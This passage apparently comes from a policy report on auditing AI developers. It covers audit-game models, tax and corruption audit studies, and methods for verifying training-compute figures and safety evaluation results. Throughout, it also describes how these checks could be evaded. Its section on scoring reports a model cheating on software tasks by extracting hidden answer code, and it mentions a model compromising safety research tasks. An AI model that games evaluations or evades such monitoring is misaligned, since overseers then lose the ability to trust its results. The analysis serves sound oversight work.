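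The auditors' skills limit how a regulator can distribute its checks. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each with the expertise or authority to check only some of the targets. Someone who can reconstruct a training run from hardware logs may be unable to judge a bioweapons evaluation. If the regulator has one specialist who can judge two of these evaluations a year, it can't honestly announce a 50% audit rate for them in a year when developers publish ten.

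## How people and firms respond to a small chance of audit

The models above assume that a developer weighs the gain from reporting a false figure against the risk. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way, mostly on taxpayers and local officials. In some experiments, an authority warns a random group that audits are coming and looks at what they report next. In others, it audits a random group and follows their reports for years. Only the warning experiments test whether the threat of an audit deters false reporting, and most of them promised an audit that was certain or nearly certain, so there is little direct evidence on how people respond to a 5% chance.

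### The Minnesota letters

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent letters telling 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and might also examine earlier years if it found irregularities. Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, compared the change in their tax since the previous year with the change in a control group twice the size, which got no letter.

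Among people with incomes up to $100,000, those who got the letter paid $87 (about 6%) more than the control group. The sample had a larger share of business owners and farmers than the state's population, and they have more opportunity to evade tax. Weighting the sample to correct for this reduces the increase to $41, which could be chance. The balance that taxpayers still owed when they filed, a more precise measure, rose by $51, which is very unlikely to be chance.

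Most of the response came from people who could hide income. Those with business or farm income who also made their own quarterly tax payments paid $186 more, almost 10% of their tax, while everybody else paid $36 more. In one very responsive group of business owners, those who got the letter sent in an average of $338 more than the controls before they filed. Coleman infers that some of them did this to avoid a penalty. A lower penalty for owning up should encourage the same behaviour.

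Fear of an audit may not explain all of this. The department also sent about 20,000 other taxpayers a letter that made no threat and told them that most people pay what they owe. These taxpayers also reported slightly more income and paid slightly more tax.

*Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found, however, that taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 who received the same letters declared less tax than the control group. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) explains this by treating an audit as a negotiation. A taxpayer who expects the auditor to find some of the hidden income and settle for part of it has a reason to start with a lower figure.

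The evidence for this is thin. It comes from 582 high earners, including controls, whose incomes vary widely from year to year, and Coleman found only a modest drop that could not be expressed in dollars. Still, people who can afford good tax advisers are probably the participants most like a large company. A developer reporting its compute under the European Commission's 30% margin would also have some room to bargain.

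### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment in Denmark with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to random members of both halves. Letters that promised an audit had a larger effect than letters that gave a 50% chance of one.

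Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither changed how much people declared in wages and other income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax authority, because people had hidden almost none of it.

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied random audits in Britain, where about a third of taxpayers have to file a return. In their 2019 working paper, Advani and colleagues set their results beside the Danish ones:

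| Source of income | Share of income hidden, Denmark | Share of income hidden, Britain | Recipients who misreported it, Denmark | Recipients who misreported it, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |

The British figures are higher partly because they leave out people with simple tax affairs. They also qualify the Danish finding, because many British taxpayers got their wages wrong even though an employer had reported them, but the amounts were small. Third-party records seem to limit the size of misstatements more reliably than they prevent them.

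In an average year, Britain's tax office selected 0.04% of these taxpayers for audit at random and another 2.8% because something looked suspicious. Even if every audit exposed every lie, deterring cheating with a 2.84% chance of audit would require a penalty of 34 times the tax saved, far more than Britain charges. Yet nearly two-thirds of the people audited at random owed no additional tax. The deterrence condition predicts much more cheating than these audits found, as it did in the standard tax model.

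About 4% of the people who underpaid owed more than £10,000 each, and together they accounted for over 42% of the missing tax. Random audits of such a population mostly find small errors, so they recover little of the money, although they measure evasion well.

### How long the effect of an audit lasts

After an audit, British taxpayers declared more tax for at least five years. The increase came to about £1,230 per person, or 1.5 times what the average audit recovered directly. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour, whether or not they had paid a penalty.

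Advani and colleagues conclude that audits work mainly by giving the tax office information. Once the office knows what somebody really earns, a much lower figure the next year looks suspicious. This would explain why the effect seems to be permanent for pensions, which hardly change from year to year, but soon fades for self-employment income, where last year's profit is a poor guide to this year's.

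The effect lasts longer in the United States. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) followed Americans whose returns the tax authority had picked at random for audit. An average audit initially recovered $1,026. Audited taxpayers then paid about $300 more every year than similar people who were not audited, and the gap was still there 14 years later. Discounted at 3% a year, the extra tax came to 3.2 times the initial sum.

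For the richest 1%, however, the data don't show whether audits improve or worsen later compliance. According to the working-paper version by Boning and colleagues, the extra tax from this group could be five times what the audits first recovered, or the audits could have made later compliance much worse.

Neither study measures how audits affect people who are never audited, even though regulators rely on rare audits to influence those people. The British programme also illustrates the commitment problem from the inspection game. The tax office never carried out about a third of the random audits it had selected, mostly because it lacked staff. Taxpayers didn't know they had been selected, so nobody outside the office could notice that the audits hadn't happened.

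In laboratory experiments, students playing tax games tend to cheat more immediately after an audit, apparently because they think another one is unlikely to follow. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters, believing no second shell would land in the same place. Advani and colleagues did not find this effect among British taxpayers, including those whose returns had been correct. They also cite a laboratory study that recruited real taxpayers and did not find it either.

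The quality of the audit may matter more than its timing. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports another laboratory experiment, which varied how much of the hidden income an audit found. Participants became more honest after effective audits and less honest after ineffective ones. A superficial audit can therefore miss a lie and also encourage more lying, because it shows the liar how little auditors find.

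The temptation to save money on audits is still strong. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) put the average cost of a face-to-face audit in the United States at $6,418, compared with $564 for an audit by post.

Few experiments separate the likelihood of punishment from its severity, as a test of Becker's argument requires. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2012) did so in the laboratory and found that raising the fine deterred participants more than an equivalent rise in the chance of inspection. That supports rare checks with large penalties, but most research on crime suggests that certainty deters more than severity, and experimenters can't impose ruinous fines.

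Evidence on companies is harder to find than evidence on individuals. In *Small Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits*, Agostini, Atal and Repetto examined all of Chile's micro and small firms and found that being audited changed firms' sales and taxable profits. The largest effects were among the smallest firms and lasted no more than a year. The tax office did not choose the audited firms at random, so part of the change may reflect whatever drew its attention to them.

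### Roads in Java and town halls in Brazil

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits on 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Normally, the government's audit agency would have checked about 4% of them. In 283 villages, chosen at random, officials learned before buying any materials that auditors would definitely come. During construction, the agency visited one village in each district concerned to show that the threat was real.

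To measure theft independently of the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each road and work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Some material is always lost without theft, such as sand blowing off a truck, so the team also built four short test roads to measure this loss.

On average, about 24% of the money was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but it also led officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives. Almost 20% of the money was still missing in the audited villages, even though their audit rate was 100%.

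The auditors' own reports help explain this. Most of their findings concerned faulty paperwork, little could have proved a crime, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main sanction was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. In the deterrence condition, a was 100%, but d was low and F was modest.

Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to decide which towns to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. In their model, most of the reduction comes from fear of the courts and other consequences outside elections, and relatively little from fear of the voters.

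*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports another Brazilian experiment, which comes closer than any of these to testing a small chance of audit. The government temporarily raised some towns' yearly chance of an audit from roughly 5% to about 25%. Irregularities in local purchasing fell, but the quality of health services didn't measurably improve. So officials do respond to an audit that probably won't happen. The experiment can't show whether they would respond to a rise from 1% to 5%, the range a short-staffed regulator of AI developers might be choosing from.

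### Known schedules and vanishing evidence

Officials in the Indonesian villages stole less when they knew that auditors were coming. The audits did not need to be a surprise because a road stays in place, and anyone can dig it up later to check what went into it.

Many American air-quality monitors operate on only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found the air about 1.6% dirtier when the monitors were off. The difference was greatest when a city was in danger of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped make the air cleaner on those days. The satellite data can't show which factories or drivers were responsible.

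An auditor can check the logs of a training run afterwards, provided that the developer locked them before the random draw. If an inspector watches a safety test live, a developer that knows the date can put its best staff on that test and run the others less carefully. The regulator would have to keep the date secret, or require complete records of every test and choose among them afterwards.

A drawback of choosing audits at random is that it ignores what the regulator already suspects. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, which doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest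 up to ten times a year. A model fitted to the experiment suggests that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

A public lottery still guards against favouritism, but a regulator of AI developers that chose every audit this way would ignore what it had learned from tips, odd figures and earlier audits. It would do better to reserve some audits for claims it has reason to doubt.

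### From thousands of taxpayers to a few developers

Where audits changed behaviour, people usually had something to hide that nobody else had reported, and a finding had consequences, such as a tax bill, a court case or a public reading of the results. Developers of large AI models have figures that nobody else reports. Whether a finding would have consequences for them depends on the law and on the regulator's willingness to use it. A published finding might also embarrass a developer in front of its customers, as the public readings embarrassed village officials, but no experiment has measured how much such a large company would care.

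The British results suggest how an audit could have a lasting effect on a developer. An auditor who has rebuilt one training run knows how many chips the company had and what share of their peak speed they reached. If the company uses the same chips for its next model, an implausibly low compute figure will be easier to spot. Safety results resemble self-employment income, because a new model's abilities can differ greatly from the last one's, so an old audit would soon stop being a useful benchmark.

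Companies also differ from individual taxpayers in ways that could make audits either more or less effective. An individual can hide cash income without telling anyone, while falsifying a training log would probably involve several employees, any of whom might object. But a company can pay specialists to study how audits work and find their weaknesses. The most relevant tax results should be those for rich taxpayers, who can also hire expert advisers, but these results are the least reliable.

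A regulator couldn't easily fill this gap with its own experiment, because six developers are far too few. Before the Minnesota letters went out, a simulation showed that the department would need about 1,600 taxpayers for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in tax paid.

The regulator could instead vary the audit rate between different claims made by the same company. Olken faced a similar problem in Java, where officials who saw auditors in the next village might expect a visit themselves, so he audited either all of the study's villages in a district or none of them. The same staff may prepare many of a company's claims, so auditing some claims more often would probably make staff more careful with the rest. The company's reports might improve, but the regulator would have no unaffected claims for comparison.

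## Checking a training-compute figure

An audit's detection rate for a false compute figure depends on how the developer made it false. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer reports 9 × 10^24. If the developer altered the records of the training run, an auditor who re-runs random parts of it may find one that doesn't match. But the developer may instead have left out a whole stage of the work, such as generating private training data, which the European Commission generally wants included. The records in the report would then all be true, and the auditor could re-run all the reported work and find nothing wrong. Because the detection rate is zero in that case, no penalty is large enough to deter the omission.

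Finding an omission requires a completeness check, which starts from evidence outside the report, such as how many chips the developer had. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) borrows a distinction from arms control, where inspectors have to establish both that a country has declared all its equipment and that it uses the equipment as declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for undeclared work in data centres the auditor knows about from the search for it in hidden ones.

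### Re-running random pieces of a training run

An auditor can't check a training run by repeating it and comparing the finished models. Training starts from random numbers, so two honest runs of the same procedure end with different parameters. But a few dozen steps that start from the same parameters and use the same data in the same order give almost the same result every time.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use this to let scientists verify one another's training runs:

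1. Before training, the scientist posts a full description of the run, including the data, the model's design and the settings.
2. During training, the scientist saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters and of whatever else the program needs to continue from there.
3. The scientist locks the checkpoints by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them.
4. A random draw then picks the segments to check.
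5. For each one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the 50 steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

Small differences are normal because some chips don't give exactly the same result twice. So the verifier allows a tolerance based on how closely segments of its own training run can be reproduced.

Suppose a scientist invented a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k of them. The run passes only if every draw lands on a genuine segment, so its chance of passing is at most

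(1 − s)^k

If 10% of a run's segments are invented, a verifier who draws 10 segments at random will miss all the invented ones about 35% of the time. The chance of missing them in k draws is 0.9^k, so the verifier needs 29 draws to bring it below 0.05 and catch the invention with 95% probability.

| Share of run invented | Predicted to survive 10 draws | Survived 10 draws in tests | Draws needed for a 95% chance of detection |
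|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | Not tested | 299 |
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% | 29 |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 5 |

The tests used three kinds of small neural network, with 45 runs of each kind at each level of invention. The 49% pass rate was higher than predicted, mostly by chance. In 21 of the 22 runs that passed, no draw landed on an invented segment. In the other, a draw landed on a partly genuine segment, and the tolerance was loose enough for it to pass.

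The chance that an audit detects fabrication affects the penalty a regulator needs. If the regulator audits 5% of reports and checks 10 randomly drawn records in each audit, the penalty must be about 30 times the developer's gain to deter it from fabricating 10% of its records. If each audit checks 29 records, a penalty of about 20 times the gain is enough.

More draws also make an honest run more likely to fail. Nguyen and colleagues' full procedure rejected no honest runs for two of the networks, but it rejected 4.4% of honest runs for the third, whose results were the hardest to reproduce. Re-running segments accounted for about 3 percentage points of that. If each draw carried the same independent risk, 29 draws would reject roughly 8% of honest runs of that kind.

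The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, which would be far too much for a large AI model. Nearly all of that time goes to the verifier's own training run, which sets the tolerance and supplies typical training statistics to compare with the scientist's. The statistics did not help catch invented runs, because a scientist could copy them from genuine training. None of the detectors did much better than chance at telling invented runs from honest ones. Re-running the 10 segments took about a second, or 1.5% to 13% of the retraining time.

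That share should be far smaller for a long run, because the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the run's length. If a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 segments, re-running 29 of them takes 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 16 hours on 1,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed.

Nobody has tried this at close to that size. The tested networks had at most 500,000 parameters, while the modest language model in the European Commission's example has 3.8 billion. The results of large training runs also depend on the exact hardware, as Baker and colleagues note, so an auditor with different chips might struggle to reproduce even an honestly reported segment. They add that in some experiments random variation was small compared with the signs of tampering.

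### Evidence from larger models

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. Its system, AFTUNE, divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider locks a record of each block's inputs and outputs. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a protected part of the provider's processor recomputes them without revealing the model.

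For a model with 8 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have an 87.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps, and a 99.3% chance if the provider skipped half. Seven draws under the SciCheck formula would give almost the same rates. Changes confined to a small part of the work are harder to find. If the provider replaced 10% of the training examples, checking 20% of all blocks would detect it only 36% of the time. Checking only the blocks where data enters the model works much better.

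Keeping these records slowed training by 11% to 36% on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the records took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The slowdown was smaller for larger models and coarser blocks. Even an 11% slowdown would be expensive on a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, so a regulator would have to accept sparser records and therefore longer segments to re-run.

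Both systems build on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which the trainer logs checkpoints and data, and a verifier re-executes part of the log. Later work showed that a dishonest trainer could forge a passing log with less compute than honest training takes. Baker and colleagues list extra requirements that would make this harder, such as a random starting point and data order that the verifier can confirm. Researchers have tested few of these requirements, and a fixed random order doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test forgeries designed to survive re-execution, so their detection rates apply only to cruder forgeries.

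SciCheck and AFTUNE are also designed to catch people who claim to have done more computing than they did. A developer just above a legal threshold wants to claim less, and inventing training steps would only raise its reported total. But if an auditor asks it to account for all its chips' time, it could invent steps to hide time spent on undeclared work.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest requiring each segment to start from exactly the parameters with which the previous one ended, and the last segment to end with the finished model. If the auditor can also confirm the random starting point, a developer can't simply omit a month from the middle of its main run. Omitting work outside that chain, such as generating training data with another model, would still leave no gap.

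### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares what a developer's chips could have done with the work it has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure. A data centre keeps a register of how it used its chips, and an auditor verifies as many entries as possible, partly by re-running samples. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip time is too short for a violation.

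A developer that runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours. If it reports a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at half of peak speed, that run takes about 5.1 million chip-hours, and the developer may say that the rest went on serving customers and on research that doesn't count towards the model. Another 10^24 FLOP would take only about 560,000 chip-hours and bring the model up to the European threshold of 10^25. To be sure that the model stayed below the threshold, the auditor must therefore account for nearly 98% of the chips' time.

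This check gets harder as companies grow. With 100,000 such chips running for a year, the auditor would have to account for all but 0.06% of the chip time. Compute accounting can probably expose a large secret training run, which is mainly what its proponents want, but it is much less suited to determining whether a model took 9 or 11 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Even for declared work, the auditor doesn't know exactly how much chip time to allow. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe uses the formula

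chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The auditor has to assume a high utilisation. Otherwise a developer that trains more efficiently than assumed could finish its reported run in fewer chip-hours than the formula allows and use the rest for something else. But a high assumption makes inefficient developers look suspicious. If the auditor assumes 50% and an honest developer reached only 35%, its run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP took 7.2 million chip-hours, of which the formula accounts for 5.1 million. At 50% utilisation, the remaining 2.2 million would appear to be enough for another 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

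Measuring the chips' actual operations would avoid the guess about utilisation, but the count would include repeated calculations. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that can be quicker than storing the results and fetching them later. If a developer claims 10^25 FLOP, the minimum needed to train its model, and the auditor finds that the chips performed 1.5 times as many, the extra 5 × 10^24 may all be repetition, or some of it may be undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could exploit this gap.

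An auditor could limit how much repetition it accepts, but Baker and colleagues point out that allowing none would make training substantially less efficient. Re-running a few segments and counting the operations would give a better estimate of how much repetition the declared program needs, provided the developer really used that program.

### Figures signed by the chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting meters inside AI chips to record clock cycles or other signs of activity. Each chip would sign its readings with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the readings came from that chip. A regulator could add up the signed readings for a training run and compare the total with a legal threshold.

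A signature shows that a reading came from a particular chip, but not that the developer handed over the readings from every chip, so O'Gara and colleagues also want a way to identify the chips used in a run. The meters would have to resist tampering by well-equipped owners, and the developer could spread the work over several data centres.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. The processors in a data centre could jointly certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the exact figure. This would suit a developer that wants to prove its training run used fewer than 10^25 operations while keeping its methods secret. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some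 version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

Such a certificate would come close to a completeness check for chips that have the equipment. It would not help with chips that developers already own unless someone retrofits them.

### What a power meter can reveal

A power meter on the cable into a data centre doesn't depend on the developer's hardware or software. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their power use rises and falls in step, and a meter can detect this pattern.

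Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, October 2026) tested a detector that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. They simulated a data centre that had declared it was mainly answering users' requests. When the operator did not try to hide its training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, and it raised a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without a main training run. At that rate, an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, so the researchers combined a day's readings before accusing an operator.

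The researchers also tested eight kinds of concealment, most of which hid very little. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. They set the test's false-alarm rate at 0.1% per run, and it wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated honest days. Watching the missed runs for longer wouldn't have helped much, because the evidence against nearly all of them was not growing.

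In an experiment with a small language model, the two forms of concealment that hid the most required 93% and 267% more computing to train the model equally well. The test missed 13% of the runs that used the first form, but it caught every run that used the second, always within six hours. If the 93% figure held for large models, a developer hiding a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 2.3 × 10^25. The extra computing would reduce whatever the developer gains by lying. A permanently installed meter also makes the audit rate 100%, and with a detection rate of 87%, a penalty of only 15% of the gain would be enough to make lying unprofitable on average.

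These numbers are of limited use for checking a compute figure, because the detector shows that some training is taking place but not how much or for which model. The best-known developers train models openly for most of the year, so their meters would show the training pattern anyway. The method is better suited to checking a site that has declared it does no large training, though some other repetitive work also triggers the detector.

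All the data were also simulated. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to construct the part representing ordinary customer use, and they haven't checked it against real readings. An auditor would also need a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a data centre's total energy use is a weak guide to how much computing it did, because the energy needed per operation varies widely. Suppose a meter records 100 units of energy and the declared work could have taken anything from 80 to 100. Up to 20 units might then have powered something else, and the meter can't show whether they did.

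The study expresses hidden work as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared kind of arithmetic. In the worst case, the power readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some other kinds of arithmetic faster. The 1.16 is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 0.41. Under the tightest restrictions considered, the upper limit fell to 0.059. For chips capable of 2 × 10^25 FLOP over the period, hidden work could still reach about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take a model from 9 × 10^24 across the European threshold.

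### Chips in places nobody declared

A meter at a known data centre cannot detect chips elsewhere. Parshall considers whether electricity companies could find them, starting with the smallest group that one proposed treaty would require owners to register, equivalent to about 16 H100s. With cooling, such a group draws around 26 kilowatts day and night, as much power as 20 American households. Few businesses use power that steadily; of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 did.

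BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, has found loads of this size in practice. It compared readings along its power lines with customers' meters to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts and that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak. BC Hydro reduced the theft by more than 80%.

Power data alone wouldn't identify every hidden site. Parshall expects that finding the rest would, in many scenarios, require about as many physical inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year. The estimate excludes sites that generate their own power.

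That effort would be out of proportion for a compute report from a well-known company, though it might make sense under an international treaty. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s nearly eight months at half their peak speed, and a company that didn't own those chips would have to rent them. A regulator could start by asking cloud providers for the company's bills.

### How the 30% margin weakens every check

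Even an exact measurement might not prove that a developer lied, because the European Commission allows a 30% margin. If a developer reports just under 10^25 FLOP, the true total can be as high as 1.3 × 10^25 and still fall within that margin. An auditor who finds 1.2 × 10^25 can therefore show that the model is above the threshold without showing that the report was dishonest.

The auditor's own errors widen the gap. Suppose its estimate may be up to 20% too high or too low. To be certain that the true total is above 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it needs a result above 1.56 × 10^25. A model trained with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the threshold, could still produce a result below that. If the auditor looks only at the total, its chance of exposing a 5% understatement is close to zero, not the 40% assumed in the earlier table of audit rates.

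A regulator can test a reported compute total more closely by checking the numbers behind it. By the architecture formula, a dense model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A report of 9.5 × 10^24 would fall within the 30% margin, but to get that figure from the same formula, the developer would have to enter about 7.9 trillion tokens. Training software counts tokens, so the developer could hardly explain the missing 2 trillion as an estimating error. To deter misreporting, a regulator should require developers to report parameters, tokens and chip-hours, and apply the penalty to each of them. For quantities that developers can count, the tolerance could be much narrower than 30%.

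### What an auditor could use now

Recalculating the total from bills, logs and token counts requires no new technology. Developers could also start locking their checkpoints. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras straight away, and that data centres could set up detailed registers of chip use in less than a year.

They estimated that re-running parts of large training runs would take one to five years to become workable. Much of the difficulty is finding somewhere to do it, because the auditor needs the model, its data and its code, which are a company's most valuable secrets, and has to run them on chips both sides trust. AFTUNE already works on real language models of moderate size, but only for fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the data and knows what the provider is supposed to do.

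Signed chip measurements are still proposals. Scher and Thiergart expected that one kind of add-on security processor could be ready in less than two years, but in November 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring such schemes rely on did not yet exist. Facility power meters are ordinary equipment, but nobody has tried the training detector on a real data centre with many chips. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to evade most of the technical methods until these have been substantially researched and tested.

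Much of that research assumes that the cheater is a government determined to keep inspectors out. A regulator with legal power over a company has an easier task, because access can often replace technology, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Its staff could read the training code at the developer's offices, watch engineers re-run the selected segments on the original chips, and compare the cloud bills with the list of declared work. They could also look for the stages a developer is most likely to omit, such as generating training data. These checks would still not account for every chip-hour, but a developer that left out a stage would have to keep the bills, the code and the engineers' answers consistent with the omission.

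## Checking a safety evaluation result

Two auditors with the same token count and the same formula will get the same figure for training compute. A safety result depends much more on how the developer ran the test. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model gave harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests. An auditor can repeat the test to check that figure. But even if the figure is accurate, the model could be more dangerous than a reader would conclude from it, because the developer decided what to test, how hard to try to get harmful answers, and what to publish.

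### What goes into the 1%

The developer first chooses a set of prompts and a version of the model to test, which may differ from the version it releases. It also decides how much effort to put into drawing out what the model can do (elicitation), for instance by allowing more attempts or providing tools. A person or another AI model then scores the answers, and the developer picks the results that go into the system card.

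An auditor who receives the same model, prompts, settings and scoring rules can re-run the evaluation and check whether it produces the published number. The re-run won't show that the prompts were too easy or that the developer made too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, because it repeats those choices. It also won't uncover results that the developer left out.

The scoring rule alone can change a result more than twentyfold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, used a set of software tasks to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. It measured a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them,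 and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. All three estimates came from the same runs, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

### False, selective, weak and optimistic reports

If a developer records 15 harmful answers to 500 prompts but reports 5 in its system card, it has misreported the result. An auditor can expose this by checking the records or repeating the test.

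A developer can report selectively without publishing a false number. It could run the 500-prompt test five times and publish only the lowest result, which would average about 2.1% if the true rate is 3%. A developer can also publish nothing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately, but an audit of published results would have nothing to check for those models.

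Selecting results can also exaggerate danger. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Google DeepMind's Séb Krier accused most papers on scheming (when a model secretly works against its developers) of interpreting "cherry-picked results" to make models look dangerous.

In weak testing, the developer reports everything it found but didn't look very hard. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic draw out too little of their models' abilities, and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much they miss. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the three companies' reports on leading models from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All three companies' reports gave too few examples of the test material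 and too little detail about how they drew out the models' abilities.

The last problem is optimistic judgement, where the developer tests properly and publishes the results but draws too reassuring a conclusion from them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, gives an example. Anthropic's card reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complain that the card discloses such setbacks quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

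California's ban on misleading statements might cover some selective, weak or optimistic reports. But the law has a good-faith exemption, which a developer could use to defend an easy test or a hopeful conclusion far more easily than a false count.

### How many prompts an auditor has to re-run

Suppose the developer reports 1% harmful answers and the true rate is 3%. Even an honest developer's model will sometimes give more than 1% harmful answers in a re-run by chance, so the auditor needs a rule for when to object. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test, in which the auditor objects only if a true rate of 1% would produce at least that many harmful answers less than 5% of the time.

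When harmful answers are rare and independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number of harmful answers, the number of prompts multiplied by the true rate. In a re-run of 200 prompts, a rate of 1% gives λ = 2. Five or more harmful answers would then occur 5.3% of the time, which is slightly too often, so the auditor needs at least six to reject the reported figure. If the true rate is 3%, λ is 6 and six or more harmful answers occur 55% of the time, so the auditor would miss the false figure about 45% of the time.

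With 500 prompts, the auditor objects if it finds ten or more harmful answers. That happens 3% of the time if the developer's figure is right and 93% of the time if the true rate is 3%. Smaller lies are harder to catch. If the true rate is 2%, the auditor catches the lie 21% of the time with 200 prompts and 54% of the time with 500. The developer that published the lowest of five runs reported a rate of about 2.1% when the true rate was 3%, and an auditor using 500 prompts would detect that gap only about a third of the time.

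This calculation treats the reported 1% as exact, but an honest developer may have got a low figure by chance. If the figure came from 5 harmful answers to 500 prompts, an auditor who allows for chance in both samples has to find 13 harmful answers to another 500 prompts before objecting. This lowers the detection rate from 93% to 73%. Reading the original transcripts avoids the problem, because a developer that found 15 harmful answers and reported 5 would have to explain why it left out the other ten.

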